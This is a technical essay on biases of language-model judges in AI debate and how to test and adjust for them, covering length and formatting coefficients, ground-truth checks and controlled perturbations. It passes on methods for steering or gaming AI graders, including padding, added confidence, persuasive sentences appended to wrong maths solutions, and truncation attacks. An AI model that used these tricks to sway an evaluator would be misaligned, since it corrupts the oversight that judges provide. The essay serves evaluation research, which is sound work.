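The combined method raised Llama's score on MT-Bench but lowered it by 13 points on LLMBar. Much of the difference probably comes from how the two benchmarks treat ties. People called 97 of the 400 MT-Bench pairs a tie, so a judge that answers "tie" when it is unsure will sometimes be right. On LLMBar one answer is always better, so every tie is a mistake. The same is true of a debate about a question with one correct answer, so an undecided judge gains nothing by saying it is undecided unless the scoring uses probabilities.

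Asking for step-by-step reasoning without swapping the order was safer. It raised Claude's accuracy on LLMBar from 74.0% to 87.0% and did not lower any judge's accuracy there.

Soumik compared four methods with the plain prompt for each of five judges, making 20 comparisons on each benchmark. With that many, one or two would probably look significant by chance, so he applied the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which requires stronger evidence as the number of comparisons grows. On MT-Bench, two gains remained significant under McNemar's test after the correction, those of Claude and Gemini 2.5 Flash with the combined method. Anyone who tries several style adjustments on the same debates needs a similar correction.

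A judge can also agree more with the labels without being less influenced by style. With the combined method, Claude gained 11.5 points on MT-Bench, but its preference for formatted text in Soumik's controlled pairs rose slightly, from 0.68 to 0.73, where 0 means no preference.

### Judges who already know the answer

An accuracy test assumes that the judge relies on the arguments. Carro and colleagues checked this by asking judges for an answer before and after the debate. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued over pairs of statements, one true and one false, about scientific and technological developments that most people don't know well, such as the idea of mirror life. The judges were people or language models.

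| Judge | Correct before the debate | Correct after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.85% | 90.40% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.26% | 78.95% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.93% | 95.96% |
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |

The gains for GPT-5.2 (p = 0.044) and for people (p = 0.028) were statistically significant, but Claude's loss was not (p = 0.068). GPT-5.2's 90.40% accuracy alone would overstate the benefit of debate, because most of it was already present in the earlier answers. People began below 50% partly because Carro and colleagues arranged for about half of them to start from a false general belief about the topic.

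A style adjustment is hard to test with a knowledgeable judge because it rarely changes the judge's verdicts. If the judge gives the correct side a 95% probability, the log-odds are 2.9, and subtracting 0.5 to adjust for length still leaves 92%. The verdicts that do change are mostly on the few questions where the judge was unsure, so the number of useful debates is much smaller than the total. The results are also weak evidence of how the adjustment would perform on questions that the judge can't answer.

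Knowledge can also distort the style coefficients. Suppose the side with the truth tends to write more, and the judge already knows the truth. Its verdicts will favour longer arguments even if length has no effect on it, and the regression will mistake knowledge for a liking of length. The earlier answers offer a partial remedy. With $p_0$ for the probability the judge gave to side A before the debate, the regression can include it as a separate term:

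$$\log\frac{p_{\text{raw}}}{1-p_{\text{raw}}} = a + b\,\log\frac{p_0}{1-p_0} + \gamma^{\top} z + \text{error}$$

Here $b$ measures how far the judge stays with its earlier opinion, and $\gamma$ no longer has to account for that opinion. The regression still doesn't measure argument strength, so $\gamma$ can remain wrong for the reasons described earlier.

A more direct solution is to pick questions that the judge can't answer alone. Some debate experiments do this by giving the debaters a text that the judge doesn't see, as in the lease example. Otherwise, the analyst can report results separately for questions where the judge started out right, wrong or undecided.

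### Verdicts that follow belief

A judge can also be right for reasons unrelated to the debate. Carro and colleagues gave some of their language-model judges a general belief about the topic in the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the conversation. When given a true belief, Claude Sonnet 4 was right 91.41% of the time before the debate and 93.43% after it. When given a false one, it was right 13.13% of the time before and 8.08% after. Accuracy across both groups went from 52.27% to 50.75%, which looks like no effect, although the debates had moved each group slightly further towards its initial belief.

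Correcting for length or formatting would not repair verdicts like these, because the error comes from the belief. Zahraei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge*, found a similar problem without planting any beliefs. They collected 27,756 persuasive arguments on different sides of subjective, harmful and misinformation topics and asked language models to rate them. A bare assertion that matched what the model had learned in training scored higher than a well-made argument against it, even when the model was told to judge only the rhetoric. In 88% of the failures, they report, the models identified an argument as weak and raised its score anyway. They found the same tendency when models judged debates.

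A judge model that ignores the arguments and votes for what it already believes is hard to detect on questions with published answers. Its trained beliefs about such questions are often true, so it will have high accuracy. It will do much worse on questions where its training is wrong or doesn't cover the answer. One can look for this problem by including questions whose correct answer runs against common belief and checking whether the judge's accuracy is lower on them than on the rest.

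### Questions that nobody has settled

An accuracy test needs questions with known answers, but people most want debate for questions they can't check. A style adjustment that works on the first kind may not work on the second. For example, a textbook question may have a short, decisive argument for the right answer, whereas an open question may need a long argument with many qualifications. A length coefficient estimated on textbook questions could then be wrong for open ones, much as the correction that worked on RewardBench failed on mathematics.

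Most debate experiments count a debater as lying when it defends an incorrect statement, but a lie also requires the speaker to believe the statement is false. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* therefore used subjective questions and measured the models' beliefs before they argued. These questions have no answer key, so no one can measure a judge's accuracy on them.

An analyst can narrow the gap by using questions that specialists can answer but the judge can't. Which questions qualify depends on the judge. Carro and colleagues' statements left plenty of room for people to learn from a debate, but GPT-5.2 could already judge most of them correctly without one. A set of labelled questions that suits one judge may be too easy for the next model, so the analyst has to test each new judge on the questions before the debate.

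## When style carries information about the right answer

A style adjustment can lower accuracy even when it measures the judge's reaction to style perfectly, because style sometimes correlates with being right. In the subletting example, the honest debater needed only one clause, so the shorter side was correct. Suppose instead that the lease forbids subletting in one clause and allows it in a later amendment. The debater with the correct answer has to quote both passages and explain why the amendment takes precedence, while the opponent only has to quote the clause. Over many leases like this one, the longer argument would usually be right, so a judge who favored longer arguments would be more accurate.

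When an argument's length correlates with whether it is right, adjusting for length removes evidence. Whether style is informative in this way depends on the questions and the debaters, and the correlation can run in either direction, so brevity is informative if the shorter side is usually right. Losing this evidence is a separate problem from over-correction, where an adjustment removes more than the judge's own reaction to style.

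### A judge with two signals

A small model shows how large the effect can be. Suppose each side is correct in half of the debates and the judge receives two signals. The content signal $C$ is +1 if the substance favours side A and −1 if it favours side B, and it points to the correct side 70% of the time. The length signal $L$ is +1 if side A wrote more and −1 if side B did. The longer side is correct with probability $q$ (a different quantity from the argument strength that had this letter earlier). The signals are independent given the truth, so once we know which side is correct, an error in one signal is no more likely because the other is wrong. The judge combines them like this:

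$$\log\frac{p_{\text{raw}}}{1-p_{\text{raw}}} = 0.8\,C + 1.0\,L$$

When length and content favour the same side, the log-odds are 1.8 and the judge gives that side a probability of 86%. When they conflict, length outweighs content by 0.2 and the judge gives the longer side 55%. The raw judge therefore always picks the longer side and is right with probability $q$. Subtracting $1.0\,L$ leaves $0.8\,C$, so the adjusted judge always picks the side that content favours and is right 70% of the time.

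| Longer side correct ($q$) | Raw accuracy | Adjusted accuracy | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 70% | +20 points |
| 0.6 | 60% | 70% | +10 points |
| 0.7 | 70% | 70% | 0 |
| 0.8 | 80% | 70% | −10 points |

Every row uses the same judge and adjustment, and only the questions differ. At $q = 0.8$, content and length favor different sides in 38 of every 100 debates, and the adjustment flips all 38 verdicts. Content favors the correct side in 14 of those debates and length does in 24, so the adjustment causes a net loss of 10 correct verdicts. At $q = 0.5$, the adjustment flips 50 of every 100 verdicts, 35 to the correct side and 15 to the wrong one.

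### How regression over-corrects

The adjustment in the table subtracts exactly 1.0 because the judge's formula is known. An analyst who estimates that number by regressing the judge's log-odds on length alone runs into the problem of unmeasured argument strength described earlier. In this model the coefficient tends towards

$$\hat\gamma = 1.0 + 0.8\times\frac{\text{Cov}(C,L)}{\text{Var}(L)} = 1.0 + 0.8\times 0.4\,(2q-1)$$

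The content signal is right 70% of the time, so on average it leans towards the truth by $0.7 - 0.3 = 0.4$. The length signal leans towards the truth by $2q-1$. Because the signals are independent given the truth, their covariance is the product of these two numbers, and the variance of $L$ is 1. At $q=0.8$ the covariance is 0.24, and the coefficient is $1.0 + 0.8\times 0.24 = 1.192$.

The extra 0.192 comes from the content that the regression omits, for which length stands in.

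Subtracting $1.192\,L$ leaves $0.8\,C - 0.192\,L$. The over-corrected judge still favors the side with better content, so accuracy stays at 70%, but its probabilities get worse. It gives that side a 65% chance of being right when that side is also longer and 73% when it is shorter, while the actual rates are 90% and 37%. The Brier score (lower is better) is 0.146 for the raw judge, 0.210 after subtracting $1.0\,L$ and 0.233 after subtracting $1.192\,L$.

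In real debates the gap in length varies, so over-correction can also change who wins. If one side's lead in length were more than about four times the typical gap, the excess correction would outweigh the content signal and the shorter side would win.

### The best weight on length

A judge who knew how reliable each signal was would combine them by Bayes' rule. A signal that is right with probability $q$ multiplies the odds of the side it favours by $q/(1-q)$, so in log-odds it adds the logarithm of that ratio:

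$$\log\frac{p_{\text{best}}}{1-p_{\text{best}}} = \ln\frac{0.7}{0.3}\,C + \ln\frac{q}{1-q}\,L$$

The best weight for a judge to give length is zero only if the longer side is correct exactly half the time. If the longer side is correct less often, the best weight is negative, so the judge should count length against an argument.

| $q$ | Best weight on length | Amount the ideal adjustment subtracts | Amount the regression subtracts |
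|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.6 | 0.41 | 0.59 | 1.06 |
| 0.7 | 0.85 | 0.15 | 1.13 |
| 0.8 | 1.39 | −0.39 | 1.19 |

As length becomes more informative, the ideal adjustment shrinks while the regression's adjustment grows. At $q=0.8$ the judge's weight of 1.0 on length is already too small, so a correct adjustment would increase it. These weights are correct only while $q$ stays the same, and debaters can change $q$ by padding their arguments.

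An analyst with ground-truth labels can estimate the right weight by regressing the correct side, instead of the judge's opinion, on both the judge's log-odds and the length signal. In the model at $q=0.8$, this regression would multiply the judge's log-odds by 1.06 and add 0.33 for the longer side. At $q=0.5$, it would subtract 1.06 for the longer side.

Xu and colleagues fitted a correction of this type on LLMBar, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and differences in length and formatting as the style features. Agreement with the labels rose from 58% to 86% on Neighbor, one of the deliberately misleading subsets, and fell from 94% to 93% on the ordinary Natural subset. The size of the Neighbor gain depends heavily on the test set. The judge picked the longer answer in 40% of Neighbor pairs, but the better answer was longer in only 13%. Always picking the shorter answer would therefore score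 about 87%, slightly more than the corrected judge. The result is good evidence that brevity is informative on these pairs, but weak evidence that the correction helped the judge assess content.

### Why more verdicts do not help

Xu and colleagues prove that, without labels, no number of verdicts can show how much of a length coefficient is taste and how much is quality if each answer has its own unknown quality and a fixed length. Suppose a judge prefers a long answer to a short one by 1.0 in log-odds. The long answer may be better by 1.0 and the judge may not react to length, or the two may be equally good and length may add 1.0. Both explanations predict the same verdicts against every other answer, so more comparisons can't distinguish them.

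On 48 sets of real verdicts from four judges, moving the length coefficient by up to 1.0 in either direction, while letting the quality estimates adjust, made no difference to how well the model fitted. Increasing the number of comparisons 26-fold didn't help determine the coefficient either. The estimate comes entirely from the prior, the assumption made before fitting any data, which here is that quality and length are unrelated.

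In simulations, the benefit of the correction fell steadily as the correlation between quality and length rose, and it became a loss at a correlation somewhere between 0.22 and 0.60, depending on the set-up. In the two-signal model, the correction breaks even at $q=0.7$, where the correlation between length and correctness is 0.4. In SummEval, a collection of machine-written summaries with human quality scores, longer summaries tended to get higher scores, and the correction reduced the judge's recall of the best summaries from 52% to 43% over 20 articles. As with Nectar, some of the loss may come from a bias toward length in the labels themselves.

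Xu and colleagues propose a gate that applies the correction only if the corrected verdicts match a few trusted labels at least as well as the raw verdicts do. With five labels, the gate wrongly switched on in 2 of 6,000 trials, and with ten or more it never did. Because the trials came from only 60 sets of answers, the true error rate could still be as high as 6%. Where the correction would have helped, the gate switched on only 22% of the time with five labels and 59% with forty.

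### Why longer answers appeal to judges

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, split the quality that determines a win rate into desirability and information mass. Desirability is the probability that the judge will accept an answer. It covers qualities such as correctness, consistency and the absence of abuse, and they define it as independent of length. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, which they measure by conditional entropy, a statistic that tends to rise with length.

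To vary desirability while keeping information mass about the same, Hu and colleagues told GPT-4 to answer AlpacaEval's instructions in ways that were, for example, biased, illogical or full of unrelated detail. GPT-4 also judged each version against its own ordinary answers. All of these versions won well under half of their comparisons, as did ordinary answers pasted three times over, which tripled the length and added no information. Answers written to be logical and relevant won more than half.

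One experiment varied information mass by requesting concise or detailed answers, with no other demands on quality. Concise answers won 16% of comparisons and detailed ones 66%. In a separate comparison across answer lengths, the win rate rose from 21% at an average of 146 words to 71% at 708 words, then fell to 67% at 913.

These experiments suggest that the judge favors longer answers mainly because they usually contain more information. But they don't establish how often the longer answer is right. Entropy measures how varied a text is, and a debater with a false case can invent varied and plausible detail. Asking for more detail may also make an answer more accurate, so the second experiment may have changed desirability too.

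Soumik tested the two kinds of extra length separately. One set of pairs compared an answer with a version expanded mostly by filler, and another compared a complete answer with a truncated one. Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the original to the expanded version, but chose the complete answer over the truncated one 96% of the time. A single length coefficient treats both kinds of extra words alike, so it would be wrong for at least one of them.

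Hu and colleagues also asked 25 people with expertise in language models to compare the answers. These people chose GPT-4's concise answers over the baseline in 10.8% of cases, compared with a win rate of 16.0% from the raw judge and 35.2% with the length control of Dubois and colleagues. For detailed answers, the rates were 61.6%, 65.8% and 54.1%. Across three models and three styles of answer, the length-controlled rate was further from people's choices than the raw rate in all nine cases. The length control seems to over-correct if the target is people's preferences, but these results are weaker evidence of that if the target is truth.

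Their alternative, AdapAlpaca, compares each answer with a baseline answer in the same 200-word band. For GPT-4's answers, the judge's win rates were within about one point of those from human raters. The nearest equivalent in a debate is to hold both sides to the same length. This avoids estimating a coefficient, but a tight limit would hurt the side that has to explain the amendment.

### Judges that penalise length

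Developers can also over-correct when they train a judge. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models on school mathematics problems with known answers. Each problem had a wrong solution, a correct one of similar length and a verbose version of the correct one, which averaged 477 words compared with 171. Several recent reward models, whose developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for length, picked the correct solution less often when it was verbose. An older model did no better than chance when the solutions were of similar length but often picked the correct one when it was verbose. In the pairs with a verbose solution, the longer solution is always right, so $q$ is 1 and a preference for length alone looks like skill at mathematics.

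Fein and colleagues found a similar problem with confident wording. When they added a phrase expressing uncertainty to the correct answer, the reward models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. If writers hedge mainly when they are likely to be wrong, hedging is informative and a judge should give it some weight. It is probably less informative in a debate, because each debater has to defend an assigned side and has little reason to admit doubt.

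### Test sets with balanced length

An accuracy test can keep length from indicating which answer is correct by using pairs in which correct and incorrect answers are equally long on average. For *JudgeBench*, Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) built 350 pairs by sampling several GPT-4o answers to each hard question and keeping the questions that got both right and wrong answers. Both answers in a pair come from the same model, as they do when a model debates a copy of itself. The correct answers average 562.29 tokens and the incorrect ones 561.16. Tan and colleagues conclude that the benchmark effectively mitigates length bias.

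Those averages could come from two very different test sets. In one, the two answers in each pair are almost equally long, so a length adjustment has little effect. With a coefficient of 1.5 on the proportional difference in length, the adjustment for answers of 500 and 520 tokens changes the log-odds by only 0.03, which can flip a verdict only if the judge favoured the longer answer with a probability below about 50.7%. Such a set can show how well a judge reasons but can't test a length adjustment. In the other, lengths differ a lot within pairs but the longer answer is right about half the time. This set can test the adjustment, and it is the case most favourable to removing the effect of length altogether.

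Length can predict which answer is correct even when correct and incorrect answers have the same average length. Suppose the correct answer is 10 tokens longer in nine of ten pairs and 90 tokens shorter in the tenth. The averages are identical, yet the longer answer is right 90% of the time. Tan and colleagues say that answers from the same model tend to be similar in length, which would make JudgeBench a poor test of length adjustment. But they report only the averages, and checking this would require the spread of length differences within pairs.

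*RM-Bench* (2024) deliberately varies style by presenting each correct and each incorrect answer in three versions: concise, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting. According to *Patterning in Practice* (2026), a language model writes the two plainer versions from the formatted original. Pairing every correct version with every incorrect one gives nine combinations. The Easy score covers the three in which the correct answer has the more elaborate style, and the Hard score covers the three in which it has the plainer style. Across all nine, style varies widely but is unrelated to correctness. The two-signal judge, with length as its only style feature, would score 100% on Easy and 0% on Hard before the adjustment, and 70% on both after it.

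That balance makes *RM-Bench* good at detecting judges that follow style. But a higher average score on it is weak evidence of how well a judge will do in debates where the side with the truth usually writes more.

### What to report

Any accuracy result should come with the length check described earlier, which here means how often the longer side is correct. *A Long Way to Go* (2023) calls this rate "length heuristic agreement" when the labels are human preferences, and found that all the preference datasets it examined leaned slightly towards longer answers. Accuracy results should also come with the spread of length differences within pairs, for the reason JudgeBench illustrates.

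The report should also give accuracy separately for pairs where the longer side is correct and pairs where the shorter side is. A positive length coefficient moves every verdict towards the shorter side. Every mistake that the adjustment corrects is therefore in a shorter-correct pair, and every mistake it creates is in a longer-correct pair. Take the earlier test of 400 debates, in which 26 flips went to the right answer and 14 to the wrong one, and suppose the longer side was correct in exactly half:

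| | Raw verdicts | Adjusted verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Longer side correct (200 debates) | 80% | 73% |
| Shorter side correct (200 debates) | 50% | 63% |
| All 400 debates | 65% | 68% |

Readers can use these figures to estimate the result for a different mix of questions. Overall accuracy is $q$ times the figure for longer-correct pairs plus $1-q$ times the figure for shorter-correct pairs. If the longer side were correct 80% of the time, the raw verdicts would score 74% and the adjusted ones 71%, so the 3-point gain would become a 3-point loss. The break-even point is $q=0.65$. This calculation assumes that the judge's accuracy within each group stays the same on the new questions, so it can't replace a test on them.

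*When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) measures how strongly judges of answers about images favour the more informative answer, whether or not it fits the image. In the original data, that preference was misleading in 32% of pairs, and the judges' accuracy was above 65%. When the researchers balanced the data so that the preference was misleading in half the pairs, accuracy fell to slightly above chance.

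The same paper defines length bias as accuracy on longer-correct pairs minus accuracy on shorter-correct pairs. In the example above, this gap falls from 30 points to 10. A smaller gap isn't always better, because if debaters write more when they have stronger evidence, even a judge who ignored length would do better on longer-correct pairs.

Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, tested a reward model trained to ignore length. People preferred the longer answer in 58% of the test pairs. The method lowered accuracy on those pairs, raised it on the others and slightly reduced overall accuracy. They attribute the overall drop to the model no longer using length as a shortcut. Some of the longer answers may also have been better because they said more.

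## Changing an argument's style while keeping its content

In ordinary debates, longer arguments are often better, so verdicts alone can't show how much length and quality each contributed. A controlled perturbation avoids this problem by showing the judge the same debate twice, the second time with the style of one side's argument edited. If the content is the same, any consistent change in the verdict is the judge's reaction to style. The test needs no ground-truth labels, so researchers can run it on unsettled questions.

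### Flip rate and signed shift

The flip rate is the share of verdicts that flip after the edit. The signed shift is the average change in the log-odds of the edited side. With $p$ for the probability that the judge gives to that side before the edit and $p'$ for the probability after it, the shift in one debate is

$$s_{\text{raw}} = \log\frac{p'}{1-p'} - \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

A positive shift means that the edit helped the side whose argument changed, and a negative one means that it hurt. The analyst works out both figures for the raw verdicts and again for the adjusted ones. The adjustment subtracts $\hat\gamma^{\top}z$ from each verdict's log-odds, and the edit changes the style difference $z$ by some amount $\Delta z$, so

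$$s_{\text{adj}} = s_{\text{raw}} - \hat\gamma^{\top}\Delta z$$

The adjusted shift is zero only if the coefficients match the judge's reaction to the edit. Argument strength distorted the regression on ordinary debates, but it does not affect the shift because the edit leaves it unchanged. An analyst could therefore estimate the coefficients from some edited debates and test them on others.

In an invented set of 100 debates, both sides write 300 words. Padding side A's argument to 600 words changes the proportional difference in length from 0 to 0.33. The judge's own reaction to length has a coefficient of 1.5, so the padding adds 0.5 to side A's log-odds, which were spread evenly between −2.5 and 2.5 before the edit. The last column gives the effect of a different edit, which removes side A's evidence without changing the length.

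| Verdicts | Flips towards padded side | Flips away from it | Shift from padding | Shift from losing evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 10 | 0 | +0.50 | −1.00 |
| Adjusted, length coefficient 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.00 |
| Adjusted, length coefficient 3.0 | 0 | 10 | −0.50 | −1.00 |
| Raw, with every log-odds halved | 10 | 0 | +0.25 | −0.50 |
| Always side A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The flip rate is 10% both for the raw verdicts and for those adjusted with a coefficient of 3.0, but the adjustment turned a judge who rewards padding into one who punishes it. Counting only flips would miss this change. The adjusted judge would mark down an honest debater who needs a long explanation, and training on its verdicts would teach debaters to leave explanations out.

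The average signed shift in log-odds can also mislead. If padding helped side A in half of the debates and hurt it in the other half, the average could be zero even though many verdicts flipped. Halving every log-odds would also halve the shift, which looks like an improvement, but the same verdicts would still flip.

### Padding, reformatting and added confidence

Suppose one debater in the lease example makes this argument, which is 23 words long:

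> Clause 12 says the tenant may not sublet any part of the flat. No later clause changes this. The lease therefore forbids subletting.

Padding repeats the same points in other words and brings the argument to 53 words:

> Clause 12 says the tenant may not sublet any part of the flat. In other words, subletting is something that clause 12 does not let the tenant do. No later clause changes this, so clause 12 still applies as written. The lease therefore forbids subletting, which means that the tenant may not sublet.

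Reformatting keeps all 23 words and changes the layout:

Clause 12 bars the tenant from subletting any part of the flat, and no later clause changes this, so the lease forbids subletting.

Added confidence makes the wording more assertive without adding a reason:

> Clause 12 states quite unequivocally that the tenant may not sublet any part of the flat. Absolutely no later clause changes this. The lease therefore clearly forbids subletting.

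The adjustment corrects only for the features it measures. If it measures only length, the reformatted argument gets the same correction as the original, and the adjusted shift equals the raw one. The confident version is five words longer, so it gets a small length correction unrelated to its tone. To correct for tone, the regression needs a feature that measures confident wording.

Making each style edit in both directions helps show whether a judge favors that style. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) produces two opposite versions of an answer for each of seven types of bias, including length, sentiment and appeals to authority. If a judge favors length, the longer version should score higher than the original and the shorter one lower. If both score lower, the judge may be reacting to clumsy rewriting. The paper treats any change in score as bias because it assumes the edits keep the factual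 content. That assumption needs checking when a language model does the rewriting.

### A second check with changed content

A judge that always picks the first side passes every test that pads an argument without changing its content, because its verdicts never change. Passing is therefore weak evidence that a judge weighs content, unless the same judge's verdicts do change when the content changes.

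The simplest check changes one word of the lease argument, so that clause 12 says the tenant may not *repaint* any part of the flat. The argument now has no evidence for its conclusion, so a judge who reads it should favor its side less. The length and layout stay the same, so the style adjustment does not affect this shift in judgment.

Edits that remove both content and words are a harder test. Suppose a debater's 300-word argument loses the half that contains its evidence, while the opponent's argument stays at 300 words. The proportional difference in length falls by 0.33. If the judge deducts 0.5 for the lost length and 0.4 for the lost evidence, the raw shift is −0.9. A length coefficient of 1.5 adds back 0.5 and leaves −0.4, which is the fair penalty. A coefficient of 3.0 adds back 1.0, so the debater gains 0.1 by deleting the evidence.

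Dubois and colleagues used an extreme version of this edit as an attack, cutting most of GPT-4's answers to a few characters. Their length correction raised the damaged answers' win rate from 3.7% to 12.2%, and would have raised it to 25.9% without the penalty on the length coefficient.

*BabelJudge* (2026), a test of judges in several languages, includes both kinds of edit. One repeats sentences to make an answer longer, while others cut sentences from the end, change numbers, remove names or shuffle sentences. The paper counts a padded answer as strictly worse than the original because the extra text is redundant. But in a debate about what is true, repetition doesn't make the conclusion less likely, so padding shouldn't shift the judge's belief in it.

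In *Judge Reliability Harness*, Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026) ran both checks on four language-model judges. Each judge graded single responses, and its score was the share of grades that matched the expected one. One test rewrote responses so that the correct grade reversed, and others changed only layout or length. On FORTRESS, a benchmark about misuse that threatens public safety, the judges averaged between 72.5% and 82.5% on three layout changes, but 50% when the grade should have reversed. Judges that tended to give the same grade whatever the text said could produce this pattern. On HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful content, the judges did no better on layout changes (50% to 62%) than on reversed grades (63%). Each judge saw only about ten responses per test, so both results are rough.

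### Verdicts that flip without an edit

Language-model judges can give different verdicts on identical text, so some flips have nothing to do with style. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, asked GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini to compare the same pair of answers 50 times for each of 29 tasks. On average, 13.6% of a task's trials disagreed with its majority verdict, with a range of 0% to 56% across tasks. The answers in each pair were close in quality, which makes disagreement more likely. Their order also varied, so some of the disagreement may be due to order.

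A perturbation test compares one verdict before the edit with one after it. Even without an edit, two single verdicts disagree more often than either disagrees with the majority. If a judge reaches one verdict in 80% of runs on a task and the opposite verdict in 20%, two runs disagree 32% of the time, so a flip rate of 15% after padding could be entirely due to chance.

A judge's verdict on the same debate can vary between runs, so the flip rate after editing should be compared with the flip rate from judging the unedited debates twice. Yagubyan found that setting the judge's temperature, which controls randomness, to zero reduced this inconsistency but didn't remove it. A majority vote over 11 trials matched the 50-trial verdict 95% of the time on average. The signed shift is less sensitive to this noise because random changes go in both directions and tend to cancel.

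### Soumik's matched pairs

Most published experiments that change an argument's style but keep its content measure how strongly a judge reacts to style. They are useful for deciding what an adjustment should correct, but they don't test the adjustment itself.

Soumik built pairs of answers to 50 questions on mathematics, coding, facts, creative writing and following instructions. In the formatting pairs, the same content appeared once in Markdown (headings, lists and bold text) and once in plain prose. He presented each pair in both orders. In the length pairs, one answer was expanded with filler, from about 64 words to about 178. An unbiased judge should call both kinds of pair a tie.

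His score is the share of verdicts for the formatted or longer answer minus the share for the other answer. It runs from −1 to 1, and a judge who always says "tie" scores 0. The last column of the table shows how often each judge chose the full version of an answer over a version cut to about 40% of its length, across 25 answers.

| Judge | Preference for Markdown | Preference for the longer answer | Chose the full answer over the cut one |
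|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 | 1.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 | 1.00 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 | 0.96 |

These are the revised figures. Some passages of the paper keep older ones, including a claim that all five judges prefer concise answers. The older scores went by the position of the answer meant to be longer, but in 16 of the 50 pairs the supposed expansion had come out shorter than the original. Scoring by actual length reversed the conclusion for three of the judges. (The paper also gives Claude's score on the cut answers as 0.96 in one place.)

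Claude's −0.12 is a net difference of six pairs out of 50, which could easily be chance. Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose longer answers too often for chance to explain. A length correction large enough for those two judges would over-correct Claude or GPT-4o, so each judge needs its own coefficient.

A judge's preference for Markdown also depends on the topic. Claude's preference was +1.00 on mathematics and factual questions but 0 on creative writing, where GPT-4o preferred prose, at −0.45. A single formatting coefficient for each judge would therefore correct too little on some topics and too much on others.

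A preference for Markdown may be reasonable if Markdown is easier to read. Soumik and a volunteer chose between the two versions of 30 pairs without knowing which judge had picked what, and they chose Markdown 57% of the time. On the same pairs, GPT-4o chose it 53% of the time and the other four judges between 73% and 97%. The human figure is imprecise because there were only two annotators, who agreed barely more often than chance, but even its upper limit of about 70% is below the rates of those four judges.

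The table shows the direction of each preference better than its strength. When two answers have the same content, even a slight preference can decide the pick. A judge that gave the Markdown version a 52% probability every time would score +1.00, but the same preference would rarely change the winner between two arguments that differ in substance. Estimating coefficients for an adjustment therefore requires the judge's probabilities as well as its picks.

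Soumik also remeasured the preferences under different prompts. Asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced Claude's preference for Markdown from 0.68 to 0.49 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 0.76 to 0.60, but it moved GPT-4o's preference for longer answers from −0.04 to +0.26. A prompt that reduces one style preference can increase another, so there is reason to run all three edits after any change to the judge.

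### Persuasive phrases in wrong solutions

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Can You Trick the Grader?*, tested wording meant to influence the judge. They took questions from six mathematics benchmarks, had GPT-4o write solutions containing errors, and added persuasive sentences to otherwise identical copies. Fourteen judge models scored each solution from 0 to 5 for correctness. All the solutions were wrong, so any increase in score made the judging less accurate.

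The largest increase was 8.0%. With GPT-3.5 Turbo as the judge, the average score over the 40 questions of the AMC benchmark rose from 3.88 to 4.19 when the solution appealed to the judge's past assessments. The paper gives full results for four judges on the six benchmarks, or 24 cases per technique, but its averages include only the cases where the score rose. The last column below averages all 24 from the published figures.

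| Technique | Added sentence | Cases where the score rose | Average change in those cases | Average change in all 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | The method matches reasoning the judge has supported before | 22 | +3.55% | +3.2% |
| Authority | An expert has validated the solution | 18 | +2.49% | +1.5% |
| Majority | About 93% of people agree with the solution | 11 | +1.41% | −0.7% |
| Pity | The solution has limitations but took great effort | 7 | +0.89% | −1.0% |

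Leaving out decreases in score makes every technique look effective. With decreases included, the majority and pity sentences lowered scores on average. GPT-4o lowered its scores for the majority sentence on all six benchmarks, by between 2.6% and 6.5%. An adjustment that subtracted a fixed amount for claims of popular support would lower scores that GPT-4o had already lowered. The pity sentence also admits that the solution has limitations, so its lower scores may be a response to content.

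In another experiment, which resembled a debate, Qwen 2.5 14B compared two candidate solutions to each of 100 problems, in both orders. Only solution A contained the persuasive sentences. Without them, A won 36% of comparisons and B won 41%, with the rest tied. With the consistency sentence, A won 42% and B won 40.5%, so most of A's gain came from ties. The pity sentence widened B's lead, with A winning 35.5% and B winning 45%.

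Hwang and colleagues tried to remove the effect of persuasion with prompts. Telling the judge to ignore persuasion helped against some techniques but not others. Asking for step-by-step reasoning tended to increase the effect because the judge repeated the persuasive claims in its reasoning. Soumik, however, found that step-by-step reasoning reduced the preference for Markdown, so whether it helps seems to depend on the kind of style.

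### Padding and confidence in summaries

In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) tested how padding and added confidence affect five small open-weight judges. In most experiments, they paired two paraphrases of the same summary. They appended redundant text to one or made its tone more assertive, then measured how much more likely the judge was to choose it.

When the judge was simply asked for a verdict, padding and confidence each raised that probability by 4 to 11 percentage points. When a second prompt asked the judge to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency before deciding, the rise was 8 to 14 points. A third prompt, Proof-Before-Preference, made the judge write notes with quotations from the texts and then score the summaries from those notes alone, and the rise was at most 2 points.

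The third prompt looks like the best remedy, but the measure records any fall as zero, so a judge who punished padding would get the same score as one who ignored it. Tapwal and colleagues also report that between 0% and 18% of the movement in verdicts under this prompt went towards the padded summary. The rest went to ties or to the other summary, and some of it may have been punishment for padding.

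Under the third prompt, the judges also called between 82% and 94% of pairs a tie when the two summaries were equivalent and unlabelled, compared with almost none under the plain prompt. A tie is the correct verdict for equivalent summaries, but calling ties too readily would also make a judge look resistant to padding. Showing that the prompt improves judging would require pairs in which one summary really is worse. The results have no confidence intervals, so small differences between judges may be due to chance.

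### Tests of an adjustment

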